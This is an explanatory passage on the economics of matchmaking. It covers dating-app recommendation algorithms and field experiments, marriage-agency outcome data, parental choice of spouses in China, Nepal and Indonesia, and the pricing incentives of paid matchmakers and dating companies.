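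In the researchers' model, which Çeldir (2023) also presents in *Essays on Contemporary Matching and Allocation Problems*, removing this popularity bias led to fewer matches when reading messages took users little effort. Popular people can produce many matches as long as they have time to reply. The bias can also raise a platform's revenue, which gives the platform another reason to keep it.

*Reducing Recommendation Inequality via Two-Sided Matching* (Chen, Hsieh and Lin, 2023) reports a more encouraging result from a live experiment. Spreading a platform's recommendations more evenly led to substantially more matched couples than the competing algorithms did. National Taiwan University describes the test as a large randomised experiment on a Taiwanese dating app. Both findings could be right, because spreading attention should help most where popular users are already overwhelmed.

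Sekiya and colleagues tried to measure the cost of overcrowding. They assumed that a woman with several mutual likes on the same day would pursue only one of them, picked at random. If she can expect *μ* mutual likes that day, each one counts as

(1 − e^(−*μ*)) / *μ*

of an "effective date". For a woman who expects 0.2 mutual likes, each counts as 0.91. For a woman who expects three, each counts as only 0.32. People do not really choose at random, but the formula captures the fact that a man gains little from matching with someone who has no time for him.

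The researchers then limited each woman's expected number of mutual likes per day. Their method takes the highest-scoring pair in the market, then the next highest, and skips anyone who has reached their limit. They proved that this gives the same result as their version of Gale and Shapley's method, because each pair has the same score for both people. In simulations, a limit of 1.5 mutual likes a day reduced total mutual likes by about 21% compared with CoupLink's existing system, but raised effective dates by about 7%.

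### What happened on live platforms

CoupLink used the new method in the Kanto region, which includes Tokyo, for two weeks in January 2026. Sekiya and colleagues compared Kanto with two other regions that kept the old method. Likes rose by about 0.26 per woman per day, but mutual likes did not clearly change, and messages fell slightly.

The researchers traced much of this to the most heavily recommended women. Before the change, the top 0.1% had received 4.6% of all recommendations. These women liked men back unusually often, but their mutual likes led to an exchange of messages about a third as often as other women's. When the researchers left this group out, women's chance of getting at least one mutual like went up, and messaging did not change. The researchers treat the statistics as suggestive because the test compared only one treated area with one control area. A local event in Kanto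 during those two weeks could have produced a similar difference.

Rios and colleagues had a clearer success with the US app. In two field experiments, their algorithm raised mutual likes by at least 27% in one market, compared with markets that kept the company's own algorithm. The new algorithm used better estimates of each user's taste, accounted for whether the other person would like the user back, and adjusted for how often people logged in.

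The algorithm also avoided giving one person many matches in quick succession, because each recent match made a user at least 3% less likely to like the next profile. In simulations, this spacing and the adjustment for logging in accounted for about a fifth of the improvement, and the rest came from choosing better pairs.

CoupLink's test showed that simulated gains do not always appear on a real platform. This is a reason for caution about newer methods such as the one in *MODE* (2026), which produced over 10% more expected matches than comparable methods in simulations based on about 2,000 users of a large dating platform.

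### From a like to a marriage

Most first contacts do not lead to a match. On the site that Hitsch and colleagues studied, men emailed 13% of the women whose profiles they viewed. About 4% of those emails led to a match, which the researchers defined as the two people exchanging contact details or writing something like "let's meet". The researchers could not see who went on a date or got married.

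In *Happy Birthday?*, Otani (2026) used records from IBJ, a large Japanese marriage agency, to follow people through to engagement. Its members pay substantial fees, prove their age and income with documents, and have counsellors. The table shows the average outcomes of applications that members sent between June 2020 and December 2024.

| Stage | Average per man | Average per woman |
|---|---|---|
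| Applications sent | 170 | 63 |
| Trial relationships (not exclusive) | 2.72 | 1.85 |
| Exclusive relationships | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Accepted marriage proposals | 0.15 | 0.11 |

Men sent over 1,100 applications for every accepted proposal, and women sent nearly 600. These people had paid to look for a spouse, so a like on an ordinary dating app is probably even less likely to lead to marriage.

Otani's study also shows that a platform can be misled if it counts only applications and not the meetings and accepted proposals that follow. IBJ displays each member's age in years, so a woman's listed age rises by one on her birthday although nothing else about her has changed. After their birthdays, women in their thirties often received more applications, but more of these came from older men, and fewer led to a meeting. For nine of the ten ages from 31 to 40, applications that arrived after the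 birthday led to fewer accepted proposals. The largest fall was about 22%, at age 35, though this probably overstates the true effect because it is the largest of ten estimates.

Some prefectural governments in Japan also run matchmaking services that use AI to suggest partners. The number of weddings isn't enough to judge whether such a service works, because people who join already want to marry and some would have married anyway. A prefecture could find out more by admitting applicants by lottery and comparing the marriage rates of those who got a place and those who did not. To test the AI itself, it could give half its members suggestions from the software and the other half suggestions from a counsellor.

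### How couples who met online fare

In an early US study, published in 2013, John Cacioppo and colleagues surveyed 19,131 people who had married between 2005 and 2012. Those who had met their spouse online were less likely to have divorced and slightly more satisfied with their marriages.

A newer study by Kowal, Sorokowski and colleagues, *Meeting partners online is related to lower relationship satisfaction and love*, found the opposite. The researchers surveyed people in 50 countries in 2024, 6,646 of whom had a partner. Their main comparison covered relationships that began in 2010 or later, 21% of which began online. People who had met offline rated their satisfaction at 4.28 out of 5, compared with 4.20 for those who had met online. The offline group also scored slightly higher on intimacy, passion and commitment.

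The difference in satisfaction is smaller than Kowal and colleagues report. They put it at 0.43 standard deviations, but people answered in whole numbers from 1 to 5, and whole-number answers that average 4.28 must have a standard deviation of at least 0.45. The gap of 0.08 points is therefore at most about 0.18 standard deviations, which a couple would be unlikely to notice.

Both studies have selection problems. Cacioppo's survey left out couples who separated before marrying, and the marriages it covered were at most a few years old. Kowal and colleagues surveyed only people who were still together, so break-ups could distort their comparison, as they can in studies of arranged marriage. The researchers tried to correct for this by weighting people by age, sex, social status and length of relationship, but weighting cannot replace the missing data on couples who separated. People who look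 for partners online may also differ from others in personality or in how easily they meet people.

The results may have changed because dating technology changed. Many of the American couples met through websites with detailed profiles, whereas later couples were more likely to use swipe apps. Several other recent studies found no difference in satisfaction. Kowal and colleagues asked only whether people had met "online" or "in a traditional way", so they grouped people who met a partner through social media with people who followed an algorithm's recommendation. Neither study can show whether recommendations lead to better or worse relationships.

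### Race, education and class

Racial preferences affect whom people contact on dating sites. Using data from 2003, Hitsch and colleagues compared how users responded to people who were similar except for race. The odds that a white man would email a Black woman were less than half the odds that he would email a similar white woman. The odds that a white woman would email an Asian man were about a fifth of those for a similar white man. A recommender trained on such choices can learn to show people fewer candidates of other races, even if they never asked it to.

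Yet earlier research summarised by Kowal and colleagues found that couples who meet online tend to be less similar in ethnicity, education and religion than other couples. This is probably because the people someone meets through school, work and friends are often less varied than the candidates on an app.

In the two American cities that Hitsch and colleagues studied, husbands' and wives' years of schooling had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.12 for matches on the dating site. Even after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the site's users and married people, users' preferences predicted less similarity in education than real marriages show. Meeting people at school and work probably explains some of the remaining similarity.

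Making it easier for users to see who is interested in them may further increase mixing between people from different backgrounds. In *Search Frictions and Sorting in Two-Sided Markets*, Yoo, Yao and colleagues (2025) report a field experiment in which a dating platform waived the usual charge for this information for some users. These users matched with people less like themselves. Some may previously have assumed that people from different backgrounds would turn them down.

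Search filters can hide people a user would have liked but who fall just outside a firm limit. At IBJ, 77% of the searches that women saved included an income requirement, compared with 10% of men's. Men in the lowest income group met the stated age and income requirements of about 45% of women, while men in the highest group shown met those of about 70%. For women, age mattered more. Women aged around 30 met the requirements of about 89% of men, but by 50 the figure had fallen to about 48%.

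## What parents gain from choosing a child's spouse

Parents who look for a wife for their son may also be looking for someone to cook for them, raise their grandchildren and nurse them when they are old. In a 1991 survey of Shanghai and six Chinese provinces, 67% of rural husbands expected their sons to help them at home in old age, but much of that work fell to the sons' wives. Parents can therefore love a son and still benefit from a marriage he would not have chosen. His loss when they choose partly for their own benefit is an agency cost, which three economists have tried to estimate.

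### A model of loving parents with needs of their own

Huang, Jin and Xu (2016), in *Love, Money, and Parental Goods*, describe a young man who can look for a wife himself or let his parents look. Two things matter about each candidate. One is *f*, everything the couple would produce together, including wages, housework and children. The other is *α*, the love between them. The son's gain from the marriage is

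(*β* + *α*) × *f*

where *β* is his share of the material gain. His parents' gain is

*γf* + *δ*(*β* + *α*)*f*

The first part of this formula is what the parents get directly, such as money, care and time with grandchildren, and *γ* measures how much that matters to them. The second part is their concern for their son, and *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much of his gain they feel as their own. The couple's love counts only in the second part, because parents can share the couple's income and meals but not the couple's affection.

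Suppose *β* = 1, *γ* = 1 and *δ* = 0.5, and there are two possible brides.

| | Bride A | Bride B |
|---|---|---|
| What the couple would produce, *f* | 10 | 14 |
| Love, *α* | 1 | 0.2 |
| Son's gain | 20 | 16.8 |
| Parents' direct benefit | 10 | 14 |
| Parents' concern for their son | 10 | 8.4 |
| Parents' total gain | 20 | 22.4 |

The son would be better off with A, but his parents prefer B. B's larger contribution to the household adds 4 to their gain, and their concern for their son's loss subtracts 1.6.

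The parents would still prefer B, by 30.8 to 30, even if they valued their son's gain as highly as he does (*δ* = 1). They would switch to A if they needed less from the couple. If a good pension cut *γ* to 0.3, for example, A would be worth 13 to them and B 12.6.

The son may still be better off letting his parents search. If he would otherwise find A himself, their choice leaves him 3.2 worse off, so he gains only if avoiding the search is worth more than 3.2 to him. It might easily be worth that much to a shy man who knows few women. The model also assumes that he can refuse their choice, since by 1991 Chinese parents could rarely force a marriage on an adult son. If he couldn't refuse, his parents could pick B even if he could easily have found A himself.

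Huang and colleagues' assumptions don't guarantee their further claim that the son's gain, before search costs, is always lower when his parents choose. Parents with many more contacts than their son might find a bride C, with *f* = 20 and *α* = 0.2, who would be worth 24 to him. Parents who expect to benefit also have a reason to search harder, and some of that effort helps him. The model shows that parents' interests can lead them to choose a worse match for their son, but cannot show how often their wider contacts make up for this.

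Parents can also reduce the conflict long before the search begins by raising a son who wants what they want. The economists Gary Becker, Kevin Murphy and Jörg Spenkuch argued in 2015 that parents who will depend on their children try to make those children more devoted. A son raised to believe that his first duty is to care for his parents might choose B himself. By his own standards, he would lose nothing by letting his parents choose. This may not reassure someone who thinks he would have been happier with A.

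The formulas leave out what the bride gains. Her housework and childbearing count towards *f*, so a woman who gives up her job to look after her husband's parents might raise both his score and theirs but end up worse off. Her own parents may look out for her, but by tradition she joins her husband's family, so her parents benefit less from what she produces.

### What 6,334 Chinese couples reported

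Huang and colleagues tested the model on 6,334 couples from the 1991 survey. They counted a couple as parent-matched if parents or other relatives had introduced them, which was true of 48% of rural couples and 14.5% of urban ones. Only about a quarter of the parent-matched husbands said their parents had made the decision, and hardly any said their parents had forced them to agree. The study is therefore mostly about marriages in which the parents searched for a wife and the son could refuse.

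The survey did not ask about love, so the economists measured harmony instead, using a question about how couples settled conflicts. A couple scored 2 if they reported no conflicts, 1 if they usually compromised, and 0 if one of them usually gave in or a third person had to step in. The economists scored a wife's submissiveness from 0 to 3, with a point for each of three beliefs: that her career should not outshine her husband's, that a married woman should not have a good male friend, and that a wife cannot, or cannot easily, refuse sex.

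Parent-matched husbands averaged 1.6 fewer years of schooling than other husbands, and their own parents had less schooling too. The economists adjusted for these differences and for age, religion, ethnicity, current job and local income. They also tried to account for differences they could not observe, such as charm, using instrumental variables, which are factors that affect how a man finds his wife but should not otherwise affect his marriage.

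One of these factors was local custom, measured by how many other men of about the same age, in the same province and kind of area, had married women their families found. Another was the kind of firm where a man had his first job, which may have affected how many people he met. In effect, the method compares similar men who searched differently because of where they lived or worked.

| Outcome | Difference for parent-matched couples, after adjustment | Estimate using instrumental variables |
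|---|---|---|
| Marital harmony (0 to 2) | −0.05 | −1.19 |
| Wife's schooling | −0.5 years | −3.5 years |
| Chance that the wife does paid work | −5 percentage points | −101 percentage points |
| Wife's income | 7% lower | 97% lower |
| Wife's submissiveness (0 to 3) | +0.06 | +1.98 |
| Number of children | +0.12 | +4.7 |
| Chance of having a son | +3 percentage points | +54 percentage points |
| Husband would favour children who care for their parents when dividing property | +4 percentage points | +81 percentage points |

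The differences are mostly in the direction the theory predicts for parents who depend on help at home, but they are small after adjustment. The gaps in harmony and submissiveness are each about 0.07 standard deviations, and neither is statistically significant. The property question is also a weak measure of old-age support, because it measured what a husband thought was fair, not whether he looked after his parents.

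The instrumental-variable estimates cannot be right as they stand. The other couples averaged 1.04 for harmony, so a fall of 1.19 would take a typical couple below the bottom of the scale. Wives can't become 101 percentage points less likely to work, and it is hard to believe that an introduction by relatives leads to 4.7 extra children when the average couple had 1.6. (The paper's text also describes the effect on harmony as 2.54 standard deviations for each standard deviation of parental matchmaking, but its own table implies about 0.8.)

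Local custom is probably the main problem. In places where most families find their sons' wives, people may also want more children and expect wives to obey, regardless of who made the match. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may pick up these cultural differences. Men's first jobs are less open to this objection, but they only weakly predict which men relied on their families to find a wife.

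### Income in cities and villages

In the instrumental-variable estimates, parental matchmaking appeared to raise a couple's joint income by about 56% in cities and lower it by about 35% in rural areas.

This fits the idea that parents choose according to what they need. City families could buy meals and care, and the government strictly enforced the one-child policy there, so a daughter-in-law could contribute mainly her wages. Rural families had less access to pensions and fewer services to buy, and they could more easily have several grandchildren, so they had more to gain from a daughter-in-law who stayed at home.

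But after ordinary statistical adjustment, parent-matched couples had almost the same joint income as other couples in both places. The estimates also depend heavily on the method. *Love and Money by Parental Matchmaking*, an earlier paper by Huang, Jin and Xu on the survey's urban couples, measured local custom by what an older generation had done. It found that income rose by 0.53 standard deviations and harmony fell by 0.38 for each standard deviation increase in parental involvement. Taken literally, this means that parental matchmaking tripled a couple's income, far more than the 56% increase in the later paper.

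The earlier paper also has more direct evidence on how people chose, from 7,703 people who said which traits had mattered most to them in a spouse. People whose parents arranged the introduction were less likely to name character or temperament, and more likely to name family background or occupation. Their parents may have steered them towards these traits, but people who already cared about family background may also have been more willing to let their parents search.

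### How often parents and children disagree

In a survey published in 2021, Agey and three colleagues found disagreement between parents and children over the choice of spouse in 85.4% of the ethnographies they analysed. The pattern held in every region of the world.

Evolutionary researchers expect some conflict between parents and children over the choice of spouse because parents are equally related to all their children. A marriage that brings the family wealth or allies can help the bride's brothers and sisters, so her parents may accept a less attractive husband for her than she would. PsyPost's *Daughters view the physical attractiveness of their spouses as more important* (2018) describes an experiment at a Chinese "marriage market", where parents gather in a park at weekends to find spouses for their adult children. Parents tended to prefer a high-income but less attractive man for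 their daughters.

Agey's data from Nepal's Chitwan Valley show more agreement. Interviewers asked unmarried people to choose the two most important traits in a spouse from four: beauty, a good education, a well-paid job and being someone they love. They asked parents to do the same for their child's spouse.

| Pair | Chose the same two traits |
|---|---|
| Mother and son | 54% |
| Father and son | 57% |
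| Mother and daughter | 34% |
| Father and daughter | 33% |

Fewer than one in ten of the 3,307 parent-child pairs had no trait in common, whichever parent and child were compared. Random choices would match on both traits 17% of the time, and even daughters and their parents matched about twice as often as that. But more than 80% of both generations put education or a well-paid job first, so many mothers might have agreed almost as well with a neighbour's son as with their own.

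The two results differ partly because they measure different things. An ethnography describes a whole society, and it can count as showing disagreement even if most families agree. If one family in twenty quarrels over a match, an anthropologist who spends a year in a village of 200 families will probably hear about some of these quarrels. Agey's figures count pairs of relatives, so they come closer to showing how common disagreement is within families.

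The interviewers in Nepal also did not ask about caste, religion or traits that people would refuse to accept, all subjects that families often argue about. Other studies have found the most disagreement over traits of middling importance, which a question about the top two traits would miss. Parents and children who want the same traits can also disagree about which person to choose, as when a mother and daughter both want an educated man with a good job but prefer different engineers.

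For *Socioeconomic benefits and limited parent–offspring disagreement in arranged marriages in Nepal*, Agey and three colleagues ran 19 focus groups in Nepal's Dhading District. Many people, especially older ones, named caste first among the things that mattered in a match, but some parents said they would give way if a couple could not live without each other. Women of all ages wanted a good-looking husband or son-in-law, while older men said looks did not matter if the man could provide for their daughter.

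The researchers expected more conflict over a man's behaviour. Parents wanted a groom from a respected family, but young women said that a good family could not make up for a husband who drank or was violent. Parents may know less about a man's behaviour than their daughters, because a young man can hide his drinking from his elders. Relatives who have known a family for years may judge its reputation well but still be wrong about the son.

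### Whether parents choose different spouses

If parents and daughters want different things and parents get their way, husbands in arranged marriages should differ from husbands women chose themselves. Snopkowski and Hasnain (2025), in *Partner traits of women in arranged and self-choice marriages*, tested this with a large Indonesian household survey that ran from 1993 to 2015. They based eight predictions on earlier surveys of what people say they want. In all the earlier surveys that covered ethnicity, parents cared more than daughters about a shared ethnic background.

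Only the prediction about ethnicity clearly held. Among couples whom parents had matched, 94% shared an ethnic group, compared with 85% of those who chose each other. Contrary to what the researchers expected, the husbands parents chose were no richer before the wedding than husbands in the other marriages, and they had slightly less education, by about a fifth of a step on a six-step scale.

Personality barely differed either. Husbands in arranged marriages did not describe themselves as more thorough, kinder or less outgoing. Men chosen by relatives other than parents rated themselves as less original, but this difference disappeared among couples who had married in the previous five years. More than 99% of couples in both groups shared a religion, so the groups could hardly differ on that.

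The result for ethnicity is less secure because Snopkowski and Hasnain compared it without any adjustment, whereas they adjusted their comparisons of wealth, education and personality for where couples lived. Arranged marriages were more common in rural areas and among older women, who may have met fewer men from other groups. Parents may also have chosen men of the same ethnicity simply because those were the families they knew.

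Selection could also explain the surprising result for education. In Huang and colleagues' model, people with weaker prospects are more likely to let their parents search, and women with weaker prospects may attract less-educated men no matter who searches. The researchers adjusted for the woman's own schooling and wealth, but not for her looks, confidence or year of marriage. Arranged marriage had become much rarer over the decades as schooling spread, so some of the difference may come from comparing older couples with younger ones.

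*The impact of market integration on arranged marriages in Matlab, Bangladesh* also found no sign that parents secured better-educated husbands or ones with higher-status jobs. It estimated that husbands in arranged marriages had 0.7 fewer years of schooling than self-chosen husbands, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 fewer to 0.1 more. The study had few self-chosen husbands for comparison.

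A woman's own schooling predicted whom she married much better. Each extra year of her schooling was associated with about 0.7 more years of schooling for her husband. Parents in Matlab may therefore do more for a daughter's marriage by paying for her education than by choosing her husband.

These results count against the simple idea that parents trade a daughter's happiness for a richer son-in-law. They are less relevant to the Chinese model, which mainly concerns sons whose wives will help look after the sons' parents. Neither study measured love or physical attraction, where the theory predicts the largest loss. The studies also didn't distinguish parents who imposed a husband from parents who asked their daughter first.

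Women who choose for themselves may also consider only men their parents would accept, which would make their husbands more like the ones parents choose. In Central Java, women who had married since 1953 had most commonly chosen their husbands themselves, with their parents' approval.

### Family support after the wedding

Parents who arrange a marriage often take on responsibility for how it turns out. One recently married woman in the Dhading focus groups said that a wife whose arranged husband treats her badly can shout at her parents, "what kind of man did you get me?" The woman said that a wife who had found her husband herself could not share her troubles with her family. Allendorf describes a similar understanding in parts of India.

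The focus groups distinguished love marriages, in which parents approve of a partner their child has found, from elopements, in which a couple marry without permission. Parents who had approved a love match often still felt they had no right to step in later. Couples who eloped had the least support, and many participants said these couples could not complain if the marriage went badly, because they had made the choice themselves.

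Couples who elope also rarely get the gifts that are common in arranged marriages. A bride in an arranged marriage may receive furniture, jewellery, appliances or a vehicle from her parents, and her husband may receive cash or a loan to start a business. Such gifts remain common in Nepal, although it banned dowry in 2009. Families often accept a couple who eloped eventually, usually after the couple have had a child or can support themselves. Participants estimated that this takes anywhere from a month to ten years.

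Parents have a reason to choose carefully when they are responsible for the result. In the earlier example, they preferred B by 22.4 to 20. Suppose a failed marriage would reduce their gain by 15, because they would have to take their child back in and settle the quarrel with the other family. If a marriage to A has a 10% chance of failing and a marriage to B has a 30% chance, their expected gain falls to 18.5 for A and 17.9 for B, so they now choose A, as their son would.

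The same support weakens a daughter's veto, because she may lose that support if she refuses her parents' choice and elopes with someone else. Her parents don't have to threaten her if she has seen what happened to other women who eloped.

Daughters in Nepal face more of this pressure than sons do. Participants said that families treated a daughter-in-law who had eloped worse than a son who had done the same. Until 2017, the law required parents to divide their property equally among their sons but guaranteed daughters nothing. In Chitwan, daughters also agreed with their parents less often than sons did about what mattered in a spouse. Daughters were therefore more likely to want a different spouse than their parents did, and were likely to lose more by refusing their parents' choice.

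Daughters have some power too. Elopement embarrasses the whole family, and one unmarried woman said that parents now allow love marriages so that their children won't run away. Women who choose their own husbands may also get more support from them. Another participant said that a husband who has brought his wife into the house himself is more likely to take her side against his mother. A wife in an arranged marriage may have her own parents' support but less from her husband.

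Parents also expect more from arranged couples in return. Women and older men said that parents press arranged couples to have children soon after the wedding, while couples who chose each other can decide for themselves. Young husbands said they felt no such pressure, so most of it may fall on their wives. The grandchildren that parents want are the direct benefit in Huang and colleagues' model, and the wife has to bear them.

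The focus groups are better evidence of what people expect than of what families do. The researchers recruited people who were easy to reach and mostly asked what was usual in the community. Some parents may refuse to help a daughter whose husband they chose, and others may quietly take back a daughter who eloped, but nobody counted how often either happened.

Help that women could get no matter who chose their husbands would protect them without giving their parents this power over them. Nepali law now entitles daughters to an equal share of their parents' property. A woman with her own land or savings could better afford to leave a violent husband, whether or not her parents had approved of him. But the law is recent, and none of the women in the Dhading focus groups mentioned inheritance.

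## What paid matchmakers and dating companies gain

Parents who choose badly may have to take a daughter back into their home. A paid matchmaker rarely faces a consequence like that, so the matchmaker's incentives depend largely on what the client pays for. A matchmaker paid when a couple agree to marry can gain by pushing a weak match, while one paid for each month of searching can gain by delaying a good match.

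### What each way of paying rewards

| Payment | What brings in money | Mistake it encourages | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee on engagement or marriage | A couple saying yes | Pushing a weak match | Orthodox Jewish matchmakers |
| One fee at the start | Signing up the client | Neglecting the client afterwards | Selective Search, a US matchmaking firm |
| Fee per introduction | Each date that goes ahead | Overselling a weak match, and delaying a good one | Known |
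| Monthly subscription | Each month of searching | Delaying a good match | Tinder's and Hinge's paid plans |
| Paid visibility | Users who want others to see them first | Pushing a weak match | Tinder's Boosts, Bumble's Spotlight |
| Advertising | Time that users spend on the app | Delaying a good match | Free versions of dating apps |

Orthodox Jewish matchmakers customarily receive a fee from each family when a couple gets engaged, and some South Asian marriage brokers are paid on similar terms. Suppose a broker will earn $1,000 from a wedding, and a family is ready to accept a man the broker considers adequate. Three more months of work might turn up someone better, but the fee would be the same. The family might also go to another broker in the meantime, so the broker does best financially by praising the adequate man.

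A broker who lives among the families has a reason to be more careful, because a bad match may drive away future clients. But a couple's troubles may take years to show, and the broker can blame them on the couple. Economists have studied the fees of dating apps far more than those of traditional brokers, so it is unclear how often brokers put their fee ahead of a good match.

Paid visibility raises a different problem, because one user pays to change what another sees. Tinder charges up to $50 a month for features that include putting a subscriber's likes ahead of other people's, according to Groundwork Collaborative, a US advocacy group. A woman who sees a subscriber first may assume that the app ranked him first because he suits her. Visibility is also worth more when users struggle to get noticed, so a company that sells it has less reason to reduce crowding.

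### The cost of success under a subscription

A dating company that charges by the month can earn less from each user when its matching improves. Suppose a user pays $30 a month and leaves after finding a partner. If the chance of success is 10% each month, the search lasts ten months on average and the company earns $300. Raising the chance to 20% would cut the average search to five months and the company's income from that user to $150.

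This assumes that the fee stays the same. If finding a partner is worth $300 to someone, a month with a 10% chance of finding one is worth up to $30, and a month with a 20% chance is worth up to $60. A company that doubled both the chance and the fee would still earn an average of $300 per user. But a new user can't easily tell a 10% app from a 20% app, so the company may struggle to charge more for better matching.

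*Pricing Strategies for Online Dating Platforms* (Cui and Hamilton, 2022) compares subscriptions with a one-time fee that covers introductions until the client finds a partner or the company runs out of candidates. A company that has already collected the one-time fee gains from matching people quickly, because searching longer only adds to its costs. Under a subscription, a company that could control the quality of its introductions would make the most money by offering the worst ones.

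In their model, the one-time fee was also more profitable when running costs were low, as they are online, and it led to more matches as long as matching was fairly slow. Subscriptions always earned at least about 37% of the profit from a one-time fee, which may be enough for companies that want a simple product. A company that collects a one-time fee in advance may also stop trying to find a match, and one that collects it on success has to find out about the relationship and make the couple pay.

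The favourable result for one-time fees depends on the company having to keep searching. Selective Search, which Cui and Hamilton give as an example of this pricing, promises a set number of introductions over a set period. It can therefore fulfil its contract without finding the client a partner.

### Users who give up and users who tell their friends

A company that delays good matches may lose users before it profits from the delay. Suppose that when users have a 10% chance of finding a partner each month, 20% of those still single at the end of the month quit in frustration, but when the chance is 20%, only 5% quit. Suppose also that for every two users who find a partner, one new person, on average, is persuaded to subscribe.

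| What the company earns from each new user | 10% monthly chance | 20% monthly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody quits | $300 | $150 |
| Some users quit in frustration | $107 | $125 |
| Some quit, and successful users bring in others | $130 | $214 |

Better matching now earns more than weaker matching, mostly because 83% of its users eventually find a partner, compared with 36%. But these figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. Without referrals, weaker matching would earn more again if fewer than about 16% of its disappointed users quit each month.

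Match Group owns Tinder, Hinge, OkCupid and many other dating services. In its annual filing for 2025, *Form 10-K*, the company tells investors that all its brands rely to some extent on word of mouth and that users' success attracts new users. It also says that good outcomes encourage "repeat usage", so some of those outcomes must be relationships that ended.

Referrals also come early in a relationship. A couple three happy months in may recommend an app to their friends long before anyone knows whether they would have a good marriage. Companies therefore benefit from word of mouth more for promising starts than for lasting relationships.

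Competition could also limit delays if users can switch to an app that matches them better. Bumble's *Annual Report 2025* warns investors that users can switch easily, and Match Group says that many of its customers use several services. But those services may belong to the same company. Cui and Hamilton cite an estimate that Match Group had 60% of the US dating app market in 2020.

*Do Dating Apps Really Want You to Find Love?*, an INSEAD Knowledge article by the marketing researchers Yue Wu and V. Padmanabhan, summarises a model in which strong competition pushes companies to improve their matching. A company without rivals has less reason to do so, especially if it can charge high monthly fees, which stop when a user leaves. The incentive to match well also weakens when a service's value depends heavily on how many people use it, because every successful couple takes two people out of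 the pool. Patient users weaken it further because they will accept a cheaper, less effective service.

*Price of Anarchy in Algorithmic Matching of Romantic Partners* (2019) also found that competition brings dating sites' behaviour closer to what users want. It considered a site that suggests matches unlikely to last so that users will come back.

Wu and Padmanabhan also describe a recruitment firm that placed clients faster than its sales staff could find new ones. According to a senior executive, the firm experimented with less effective matching technology. This is only one anecdote from another industry, but it shows that managers can notice the conflict and act on it. Wu and Padmanabhan do not accuse dating companies of doing the same.

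### When poor matching is profitable

*(Mis-)Matchmaker* (Gieselmann, 2025) models a company with no rivals that knows how desirable each user is and decides who meets whom. In the model, everyone agrees on who is desirable, and desirable people gain the most from meeting each other. A simple version shows how such a company could profit from introductions it knows will fail.

Suppose one in four new users of a dating app is popular. When two popular people pair up, each gains $400. When two unpopular people pair up, each gains $100, and in a mixed couple each person gains $200. The app charges everyone $50 a month and makes one introduction a month.

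If the app introduces a popular user to another popular user only a quarter of the time, the search costs that user $200 on average. That leaves a gain of $200, the same as from settling for someone unpopular, so the user is only just willing to wait for a popular match. Half of the unpopular users' introductions are to popular people who turn them down, so unpopular users search for two months on average and pay $100.

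| What the company does | Average payment from a popular user | Average payment from an unpopular user | Total from one popular and three unpopular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charges $50 a month and makes a good match at once | $50 | $50 | $200 |
| Charges $50 a month and makes many hopeless introductions | $200 | $100 | $500 |
| Charges each user the full value of a good match, and makes it at once | $400 | $100 | $700 |

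A company that charges everyone the same low fee earns more from hopeless introductions than from good ones. Even a flat fee of $100, the most that unpopular users would pay, would bring in only $400 if the company matched everyone at once. But the company would earn the most by charging each person the full value of a good match and making that match immediately, which would give users good partners but leave them no better off after paying the fee.

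Gieselmann therefore asks why companies don't charge more. Apple limits a single App Store purchase to $999.99, while some traditional matchmakers charge more than ten times that. Many people also dislike paying a large sum online, and a company with millions of users may find it simpler to offer a few standard plans. Advertising can replace high fees, but doubling the number of adverts users see doesn't double revenue, so the company earns more by showing fewer adverts over a longer search. Overconfident users make it more tempting to prolong the search, because they expect to find someone soon and underestimate how many months they will pay for.

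*Optimal Platforms for Search and Matching* (Wittbrodt, 2025) seems to contradict this. In its model, a company earns most by introducing users only to equally desirable people, even if it collects fees only while users are single. The company does not know who is desirable, so it offers different plans and lets users choose. If it put more desirable people into the cheap plan, desirable users would switch to that plan, and the company would lose their higher fees.

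The two models conflict less than they seem to, because Wittbrodt assumes the company can set any price for each plan, and Gieselmann also finds good matching most profitable when the company can charge each kind of user a high enough fee. Much of the disagreement is therefore about prices. Ordinary dating apps, with their standard monthly plans, look more like the case in which poor matching is profitable.

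Wittbrodt also assumes that partners can bargain over how to share what they gain. This fits workers and employers better than couples, but he expects similar results without it. Another assumption is that less desirable people will pair up with each other. If they hold out for someone better, poor matching can become profitable again. The company in his model may also exclude less desirable users entirely, so it can match its users well without serving everyone.

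In both of these models, people know how good a match is as soon as they meet. *Search, Matching, and Online Platforms* (Antler, Bird and Fershtman, 2024) models couples who gradually learn how well they suit each other. New users join free, and the company earns money when couples separate and pay to search again. Suppose that 60 of 100 couples separate and all 120 people pay $50 to return. The company earns $6,000. If better predictions reduced the separations to 40, it would earn $4,000.

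Antler and colleagues conclude that a dating company without rivals gains from speeding up introductions but loses from improving its information about compatibility. Faster introductions make people more willing to leave a mediocre partner, because they can soon meet someone else. The model leaves out referrals and competition, which could make better predictions profitable.

### Why people may pay more for fewer candidates

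Customers may value a dating service that shows them only a few people, so limiting choice need not be a way to prolong their search. *Competing by Restricting Choice* (Halaburda, Piskorski and Yıldırım, 2017) reports that eHarmony limited how many people its customers could view and contact, yet they paid 25% more on average than customers of Match.com, which offered unlimited profiles.

In their model, everyone meets the same number of candidates and then makes an offer to their favourite, or to nobody. Two people pair up only if they choose each other. Meeting more candidates gives each person a better favourite, but that favourite has also met more candidates and is more likely to choose someone else.

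The table shows how this works if people's ratings of each other are random and spread evenly from 0 to 10.

| Candidates each person meets | Chance of pairing up if everyone prefers any partner to being alone | Chance if everyone would rather be alone than with someone rated below 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 4% |
| 5 | 20% | 9% |
| 10 | 10% | 8% |

People who badly want a partner do best with a short list of candidates, while people who are content alone need a longer one to find anyone they would accept. Charging more for short lists also keeps out people who are content alone, who would probably refuse the service's other customers. Services with short lists and services with long ones can therefore both survive.

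Halaburda and colleagues assume that tastes are independent and that both sides get equally short lists, but not that the company can predict compatibility or that long lists tire people out. If a service limited only women's lists, men would gain because women would be less choosy, but women would not gain in the same way.

*Designing Approximately Optimal Search on Matching Platforms* (2021) adds that a platform can save people time by not introducing them to anyone they would never marry. Limiting some users' options can also improve results for users as a whole, though the people with fewer options may lose out. So a short list of matches is poor evidence that a company is working against its users.

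### Company filings and lawsuits

Match Group's filings show that it gets most of its revenue from subscriptions, which generally last from one week to six months. It earns less from one-off purchases such as Boosts, and much less from advertising than from users' direct payments. Advertising is therefore unlikely to be its main reason for delaying matches, if it delays them at all.

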